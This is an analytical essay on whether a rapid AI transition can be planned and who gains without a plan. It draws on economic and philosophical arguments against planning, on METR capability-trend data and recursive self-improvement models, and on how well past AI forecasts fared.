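# Can a Rapid AI Transition Be Planned, and Who Gains If It Is Not?

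## What it means to plan a fast AI transition

An AI transition is the change in production, work and political power as artificial intelligence takes on tasks that only people could do before. Steam, electricity and the internet each brought a similar change, which economies took decades to absorb. Much of the argument about AI is over whether this change will be faster. In a *fast transition*, the change happens within years, sooner than laws and institutions usually adapt.

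People often make two claims together about a fast AI transition. The first is that nobody can plan it, because its course is too unpredictable or it moves too quickly for parliaments, courts and agencies. The second is that if nobody chooses how to share the gains, most of them will go to whoever already controls the things AI depends on: the *frontier models* (the most capable AI models at a given time), the *compute* (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), the capital to buy more of both, and the law that settles who may use what.

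Failing to plan a fast AI transition can favour incumbents, but the link is weaker than it seems. Without a plan, the existing rules of property, contract and competition still determine how income is divided, whether or not they were written with AI in mind. Even so, competition between AI makers could push prices down and pass the gains to customers. A plan can also favour incumbents, since the firms that own the models have the staff and money to help write it.

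Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes a strong version of the second claim, arguing that bargaining power, the spread of wages and market concentration affect the outcome more than the technology does. Makrehchi argues that in earlier waves of computing, ordinary people quickly began using the technology while production stayed with a few large firms, because producing at scale was cheaper. This argument relies on analogy and needs quantitative evidence to support it.

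### Predicting, steering and preparing

Asking whether a fast AI transition can be planned combines three questions: whether anyone can predict its path, whether anyone can steer it, and whether people can prepare for it even if no one can predict or steer it.

Prediction, control and preparation do not always require one another. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot influence it. A driver in fog can steer while seeing only a few metres ahead. Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake or prevent it, but a city can still enforce a building code. So arguments that the future is unknowable, such as those that build on the economist Friedrich Hayek or the technology scholar David Collingridge, do not by themselves show that preparation is pointless.

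The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw the same line in *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that when the Industrial Revolution began, people could usefully have imagined life in an industrial society and made preparations, but would have failed if they had tried to predict electricity or computers. They are more hopeful about steering AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and harms arise when someone deploys an AI system, at the end of a long causal chain, and that companies, professions and governments can intervene at each link. This argument works well for AI that a hospital or bank has to adopt before it changes anything. It is weaker for a model that an AI company uses internally to build its next model, because few outsiders have a say.

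*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work. Language models drafted the report for the research organisation RAND, under the direction of human researchers. It finds the forecasting methods immature, and its main advice is that governments ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when such AI will arrive. Defence planners similarly work out what they would do in a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

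There are also two kinds of plan. A *blueprint plan* sets out a sequence of steps towards a chosen end state. A builder working from an architect's drawings follows one, laying the foundations, then raising the walls, then adding the roof. An *adaptive plan* fixes goals, warning signs and responses in advance but leaves the path open. Hill walkers might agree to be down by dark, and to turn back if cloud covers the ridge or the summit is still an hour away at two o'clock, but choose their path as they go. The AI 2040 plan, a detailed written proposal, has many features of a blueprint, while Sarma and colleagues recommend an adaptive plan. Most arguments against planning apply more strongly to blueprints. The weakness of an adaptive plan is that its warning signs may appear too late for the responses to work.

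### What there is to gain and lose

Gains from AI can reach people as lower prices, higher wages or larger profits. Other gains do not at first appear in wages or company accounts. One is access to capability, since a person or country that can use a frontier model can do things that others cannot. Another is bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because the other side needs the deal more.

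Each of these gains has a matching loss. When prices fall, sellers who cannot match them lose income. Workers can lose wages or jobs, and firms with older products can lose their profits to newcomers. Those without access to AI fall behind rivals who have it, and workers whose employers could use software instead have less bargaining power over pay.

Three terms from economics help to track where the money goes. The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. *Rent*, in this sense, is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use, earned because others cannot compete. *Consumer surplus* is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

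In an invented example, a town's only bookkeeping firm prepares 1,000 sets of accounts a year at $100 each, taking in $100,000. The staff receive $70,000. The owners receive the other $30,000, which is just enough to keep their money and premises in the business, so they earn no economic rent. Clients would have paid $130 per set on average, so their consumer surplus averages $30 per set, or $30,000 in all. If this firm were the whole economy, the labour share would be 70%.

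AI then cuts the cost of staff time for the same 1,000 accounts to $30,000. The AI itself costs almost nothing, so this frees $40,000 a year. Who gets that money depends on who has the stronger bargaining position.

| Situation | Price | Wages | Rent to owners | Consumer surplus | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $70,000 | $0 | $30,000 | 70% |
| Rivals can get the same AI | $60 | $30,000 | $0 | $70,000 | 50% |
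| Only this firm has the AI | $100 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | 30% |
| Staff bargain to keep their full pay | $100 | $70,000 | $0 | $30,000 | 70% |

The last three rows use the same software. With open competition the clients collect the $40,000, with exclusive access the owners do, and with strong bargaining the staff keep their pay and work fewer hours. In another case that matters a great deal for AI, a company outside the town is the only seller of the model, so it can raise its fee to $40,000 and take the whole rent.

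The example also shows why a gain for some need not be a gain overall. When wages drop to $30,000, workers lose $40,000 of pay. The town as a whole gains only once they find other useful work.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can replace one input, such as labour, with another, such as machines. If it is 2, a 1% fall in the price of machines relative to wages leads firms to use about 2% more machines per worker, and machine owners receive a larger share of income. If it is 0.5, firms use only about 0.5% more machines per worker, which does not make up for the lower price, and the owners' share shrinks. Whether AI raises or lowers the labour share therefore depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

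### How fast "fast" might be

The most closely watched measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

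The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). By November the pace had roughly doubled. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. At the earlier pace the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, compared with about tenfold at the newer one. If a law takes two years from first draft to enforcement and the newer trend lasts, the horizon will grow about a hundredfold in that time.

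The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings contain a systematic error. METR also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of which jobs AI can do. Its tasks are tidy and self-contained, the people it times come to them without background knowledge, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

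Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports that last point with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated by extending METR's chart to current models are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its own work, and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to only about five doublings, or eighteen months at the present rate. But Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark overstates how fast AI is improving at real work as well as its current ability.

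In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They illustrate this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. On that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People do not speed up along with the technology, so they also compare it to living through the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would struggle to keep up too. For example, the US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting, even when a vaccine is urgently needed.

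Their case rests on a standard model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's efforts when they work in parallel. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With research effort growing at 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort must jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over a decade. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches the research work of humanity, total effort grows fivefold every year and ten-million-fold in ten years, which in the model is enough for more than three centuries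 of progress.

That leaves an enormous margin, but only if thinking can substitute for everything else research needs. More thinking does not make drug trials or particle accelerators run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that better-designed experiments, simulation and rapid advances in fields like mathematics would make up for much of the delay. They also concede in a footnote that if returns to extra effort are only logarithmic, the same ten-million-fold increase barely exceeds the tenfold threshold, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. So the thesis is fairly robust to errors about AI growth, but much less robust to errors about how research works.

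Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, building products, the decision by a person or firm to adopt them, and *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its makers into ordinary use. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and the later ones depend on habits, training, regulation and how quickly organisations can be rebuilt. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and faster cures depend on reforming how drugs are tested.

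Narayanan's view assumes no discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. On that possibility, Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so we probably can't rely on the gap for long.

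The three timescales could all be accurate, because they describe different things: what a model can do in a test, how fast researchers discover things, and how fast the economy puts discoveries to use. If they are, slow diffusion may not make the transition fair. When capability advances faster than use, those who can exploit a new model immediately, especially its makers, have a longer head start on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name inequality among the likely harms of a slow transition.

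A fast transition also makes adaptive plans harder to carry out. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest for rethinking long timelines is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. On the November trend, a horizon of 27 hours would pass 80 hours, or about two working weeks, in about six months. The trigger may come later than that, because succeeding at tidy tasks 50% of the time is easier than finishing a real project unaided. But few legislatures can draft and pass a serious law in six months, so a response that needs one has to be ready before the warning sign appears. This problem motivates proposals to prepare early, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse's call to spread data centres across democratic countries.

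## Theoretical arguments that fast change cannot be planned

Economists, philosophers and political scientists developed most of the theoretical case against planning between the 1940s and the 1980s. They argued at first against Soviet-style central planning and later against the hope that governments could foresee what a new technology would do. A faster AI transition strengthens some of their arguments and weakens others.

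### Knowledge that no planner has

Much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the examples of a partly idle machine, a half-empty ship and a surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. He argues that such facts are scattered among many people and cannot reach a central office intact, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the best decision. He adds that circumstances change daily, so the knowledge is useful only to someone who can act on it promptly. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions that depend on it.

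That person still needs some information about the rest of the economy, and gets it from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

Hayek holds that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", so his argument grows stronger as change speeds up. A ministry that rationed AI chips among hospitals, banks and laboratories would work from last year's data, and the best uses of the chips might have changed several times since then.

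Hayek objects to directing a whole economy by one unified plan, not to all planning. He describes competition itself as planning done separately by many people. He also accepts that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge available. Whether an AI model can help someone make a dangerous virus is mostly a scientific question, and experts can test for it without knowing much about local circumstances. So his argument is a strong objection to a government trying to decide which firms should adopt AI, but hardly an objection to one requiring safety tests.

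Hayek's argument also does not show that an unplanned transition would be competitive. He describes a halfway house between central planning and competition, in which organised industries do the planning, and calls it monopoly. If a few companies own the frontier models and decide who may use them, that is closer to monopoly than to a market of many buyers and sellers. Prices carry information, but they also affect who gains. When tin becomes scarce, the higher price benefits whoever still has tin to sell, and a shortage of compute enriches the owners of data centres in the same way.

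### Whether better computers rescue central planning

Hayek was responding to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and suggested that a computer could solve the economy's equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed that the Soviet authorities build a nationwide computer network for the same purpose, but they balked at the cost of more than a trillion of today's dollars.

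The Cosmos Institute tells this history in *AI won't fix central planning* because AI has revived the idea. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, for example, argue that AI could use cameras, sensors and language models to turn much local know-how into data, which would reduce the advantage of leaving decisions to people on the spot.

One reply from the Cosmos Institute is that some knowledge never becomes data. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a bank manager who meets a borrower may sense that something is wrong without being able to list the cues. This reply looks weak because Polanyi also thought that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now drive well. The institute answers that driving is a narrower task than reading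 people's intentions, but that may only mean that machines will take longer to learn to read them.

The institute's point about knowledge that does not exist yet is stronger. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. Analyzing the same surveys with more computing power would probably have given the same wrong answer, because many people wanted a Walkman only after Walkmans existed. AI could even make planning harder. The planner would have a better computer, but so would every firm, and the planner would have to predict what all those firms were about to invent with AI.

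These arguments do not rule out partial planning. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay points out that a state with machine vision, sensor networks and language models could plan far more than it does now without replacing prices, and could do a lot of damage that way.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper turned the point about future knowledge into a general argument against predicting history. He set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which a blog post, Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes at length. The core of it has three steps:

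1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper defends the second step by saying that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. That seems right about the content of a discovery, but less so about the pace of progress. For decades engineers correctly expected chips to hold ever more transistors, without knowing which inventions would make it possible. METR's doubling time is similar, since it doesn't identify which ideas will lengthen the time horizon. Popper would have called it a trend, and he warned against mistaking trends for laws. A trend depends on conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and can change or reverse when those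 conditions change.

Popper himself also limited the argument, leaving room for conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An adaptive plan consists largely of these. Planners need to know whether their response would work if a model could carry out a serious cyberattack alone, and they can often test that beforehand without knowing when a model will be able to do so.

A blueprint that sets out each step to 2040 fares worse, because whoever writes it is partly planning for discoveries that nobody has made. Popper rejected large-scale social planning on those grounds. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, watches for harmful side effects and corrects them.

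### Small steps in a fast transition

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar recommendation by looking at how officials work. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he contrasted two ways of making policy, which the University of Utah's teaching notes *"Muddling Through"?* compare. In the root method, officials settle their values first, then examine every policy that might serve those values and pick the best. Officials using the branch method compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and work out their values as they choose.

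Lindblom argues that officials cannot really follow the root method on complex questions. People disagree about values and often discover their own priorities only when they face a real choice, and no office has the time or information to analyse every option. He favours the branch method partly because its small steps keep mistakes small, so officials can learn from each step before they take the next.

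AI might ease the shortage of analysis, though not the disagreement about values. But speed is a bigger problem for Lindblom's muddling through. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that it works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. A fast transition does not meet at least the last two conditions. On the November trend, an official who reviews AI policy once a year would find time horizons about ten times as long at each review, and experience with the old models might be a poor guide to the new ones. Krier's criticism of the AI 2040 plan relies on trial and error, which has the same weakness and also works only if people can survive and reverse the errors.

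### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives a reason to expect governments to act at the wrong time. While a technology is new, they could easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the same dilemma, attributes much of this later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and have an interest in its continuing. Delay therefore tends to help those who already profit from the technology.

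Collingridge's dilemma makes control impossible only if a technology becomes too hard to change before its harms are well enough understood, and this varies from harm to harm. Fraud with cloned voices shows up within weeks, but the effects on children who grow up with AI tutors may take a decade or more to appear. A fast transition makes slow-appearing harms harder to deal with, because schools and firms come to depend on AI sooner while the evidence takes just as long to arrive.

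Collingridge still advised governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that perform well even when people make mistakes, and to choose paths they can correct. In Genus and Stirling's account, this is easier with many small units than with a few very large ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, looks much more like the few large units.

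The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how one technology can permanently take over a market without anyone deciding that it should. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

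Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers choose between technologies A and B, that a customer's own preference is worth 10 points, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to it. At first everyone buys what they prefer, and the lead passes back and forth by chance. Once A is 11 customers ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. B could have won just as easily. It takes 121 customers on average for one technology to get that far ahead, and nobody can know at the outset which one it will be.

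Arthur concludes from increasing returns and small chance events that the winning technology is unpredictable, may be the worse one, and may be impossible to dislodge with a modest tax or subsidy. Economists dispute how often the worse technology has won. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found little good evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, the favourite example, is such a case.

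Even if Arthur is right, steering can still work. Early on, a planner can't tell which technology deserves support, but a small push can decide the outcome. In the example, a government that bought 11 copies of B before anyone else arrived would permanently settle the market in B's favor. A company could do the same by giving away 11 copies, and companies with money to spend may well move first. How far this applies to AI depends on how easily customers can switch. Moving from one chatbot to another takes minutes, while a firm that has built its software around one supplier's chips may be stuck for years.

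### Markets that governments made

Michael Polanyi's brother Karl, an economic historian, argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the British government had to act continually to create free markets in labour, land and money in the nineteenth century, and that an economy without a plan is therefore not the natural state of things. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. The Poor Law reform of 1834, for instance, aimed to stop relief to able-bodied people outside the workhouse, which pushed them to look for paid work. Laws on factory hours and public health came later and piecemeal, as politicians of different parties reacted to particular harms.

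Polanyi's history undermines the idea that leaving AI alone would be neutral. If legislatures don't decide whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books, or who pays when an AI agent causes damage, courts will, using older laws. But the history does not show that Parliament foresaw or controlled the industrial economy that followed. It is also partly compatible with Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, published in the same year, which accepts that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework.

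### Whether the future of AI is already written

Hayek and Popper argued that nobody can know enough to plan the future, while technological determinists argue that nobody can change it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the determinist argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They write on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and end the essay by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

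They begin with evidence that technologies arrive in a fairly fixed order, soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed jet engines separately in the 1930s. Spanish soldiers who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, street grids, tax collectors and a standing army, in a civilisation that had developed separately from theirs for over 10,000 years.

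Barnett and colleagues then argue that societies manage to restrain a technology only when it has a good substitute or pays off slowly. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and human cloning because it would take at least decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. AI that fully replaces workers also has no substitute and would pay off quickly, so Barnett and colleagues conclude that someone will build it whatever others decide.

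This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's title. It suggests that useful inventions are hard to stop, because no single inventor is essential, but we can learn little from it about how people will use an invention or who will profit. In one of the essay's own examples, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones on 14 February 1876. The world would have had the telephone without Bell, but he got the exclusive right to it because lawmakers had chosen to grant patents.

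The same is true of nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have and nobody has used in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" for a technology that humanity cannot forgo. That is a good deal of what advocates of planning want, since a delay of two or three years would be a large part of a fast transition.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can still choose which technologies to advance, an approach called differential technology development. A defence against a new kind of cyberattack is far more useful a year before the attack than a year after it, even if both are inevitable. The essay *human agency at stake*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

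Determinism is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is too unpredictable to plan for. If full automation is certain, governments know enough to start deciding how people without wages will get an income.

### Rules that arrive late

Speed is an obstacle to planning even when everyone agrees where AI is heading. If a rule takes *L* months to go from first draft to enforcement and a capability doubles every *T* months, the capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) by the time the rule applies. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and a rule that takes 18 months, that factor is 2^5, or 32. A rule drafted for models that can do 27-hour tasks would then apply to models that can do 864-hour tasks, which is about five months of full-time work.

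| Time to make the rule | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 1,024 times |

The formula can also give a deadline. If a legislature wants its rules to take effect while AI systems are at most four times as advanced as when it starts drafting, it has two doublings to finish. Two doublings used to take 14 months and now take about seven.

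These factors depend on what METR measures. A constant error in the time horizons would cancel out, because the formula compares one horizon with another. But adoption is slow and METR's tests are narrow, so a model that can do tasks 32 times as long does not have 32 times the effect on jobs or safety.

Some rules also go out of date much faster than others. A rule that lists dangerous models by name is outdated at the next release, while a rule that makes developers pay for the damage their models cause applies just as well to a model 32 times further along, provided that courts can still work out what caused the damage.

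Lawmakers can also pass a rule in advance that takes effect when models reach a stated level. *L* then covers only the time needed to notice this and respond. If that takes one month instead of 18, the factor falls from 32 to about 1.2.

All of this assumes the doubling time stays the same. If it halved nine months into an 18-month process, the factor would be 181 instead of 32.

### Whether AI progress could speed itself up

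The doubling time might fall if recursive self-improvement takes hold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*. They mean progress in AI capabilities that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the compute for training stop growing. In their model, it happens when

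return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They set the return to research at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on capabilities at 6.5, based on how models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, rise with compute. The remaining term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

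Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they also think the return is rising.

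Small changes in the inputs can reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. However, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over those 16 points comes to about 4% per point, below either threshold.

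An acceleration might also be largely confined to programming, mathematics and other work with checkable answers. A shortage of compute or political opposition could slow it too. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so some institutions can act quickly without a national plan.

If the acceleration did come, Cunningham and colleagues expect its speed to cause problems. The cost of moving workers into new jobs may rise with the pace of change, as some economists think it did when Chinese imports surged into the United States. Regulators, legislatures and courts might fall behind. Political elites could use a temporary spike in power to capture institutions. And a company or government with a small technical lead might end up far more capable than anyone else.

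They discuss these possibilities but do not derive them from their model, which contains no courts or elections. Simple arithmetic does support the worry about small leads, though. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is about three times ahead. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, the same six months puts it ten times ahead.

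## How well people have forecast AI and its effects

Since 2022, researchers have been collecting dated, numerical forecasts about AI, and enough of the dates have now passed to check some of them. These checks directly test the claim that nobody can predict the path of a fast AI transition. Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. They overestimated some of its effects on business, jobs and public opinion and underestimated others, which makes those errors harder to correct for.

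### What AI can do

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with numerical forecasts made beforehand. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

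Todd's own forecasts were among those that were too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most other forecasters expected lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

One of Todd's explanations is that people misread how scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every four months. After 20 months it is 64%, but someone who saw the first rise and assumed the score would keep gaining two points every four months would expect 12%.

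Forecasters in 2022 also underestimated AI progress. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

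Superforecasters did no worse than the experts across all 38 questions, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Scepticism about new technology therefore made the superforecasters' predictions more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

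Both groups have since raised their expectations, though perhaps not enough. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May, it asked them to predict the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year (METR's usual time horizon uses 50%). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the results. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it did before the recent speed-up, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

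These errors don't show that AI's abilities were unpredictable. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. There can also be more than one trend to extend. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, and often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends.

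Discoveries are harder to forecast than scores because they have no trend to extend. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected AI's capacity for original insight to lag well behind its ability to solve problems with known answers.

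Calling company leaders only a little too optimistic understates their error. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months. At the upper end, that is three times as long as they predicted, and a government that had prepared for their date would have waited another year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, lists misses by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all of whom named dates that were too early. Musk, for example, expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

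### The AI 2027 scenario

Most forecasts predict a single number. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a connected story of AI progress up to superintelligence, with many checkable details. The same group later wrote the AI 2040 plan, so the group's forecasting record is some evidence of how well it can foresee the conditions a plan would face.

The AI Futures Project grades itself by estimating the pace of actual progress relative to its scenario. If progress that the scenario predicted would take 12 months really takes 16, the pace is 75%. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

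Part of that increase may have come from the second grading dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was clearly wrong. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. Still, a scenario whose timing is off by a quarter is more accurate than most of the forecasts Todd reviewed.

Several of the larger forecasting errors were about people and politics. The group says its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though it also questions the survey it used to measure this. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made buying compute a priority, but the group has seen no sign of that. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the group estimated that the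 real lead was at most two months. The size of the lead affects who profits, because close rivals put pressure on each other's prices.

The most dramatic part of *AI 2027* is still untested. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then becomes far faster. The scenario's rough accuracy about earlier developments is weak evidence that it is right about what happens after AI takes over the research.

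### Limits of the record

Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have resolved, so most of its forecasts have not been tested. The same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four of its AI questions, so the four underestimates may be closer to one piece of evidence than four.

Short-run accuracy may not predict good long-run judgement. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Long-range forecasts about AI are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before. The researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, and small changes in wording could move an answer by 10 to 15 years.

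The results also depend on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger counts one hit among five settled predictions, but it picks the most prominent ones. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 full hits among 69 predictions that it chose and made itself. Neither figure means much unless we know how difficult the predictions were.

### Effects on business, opinion and jobs

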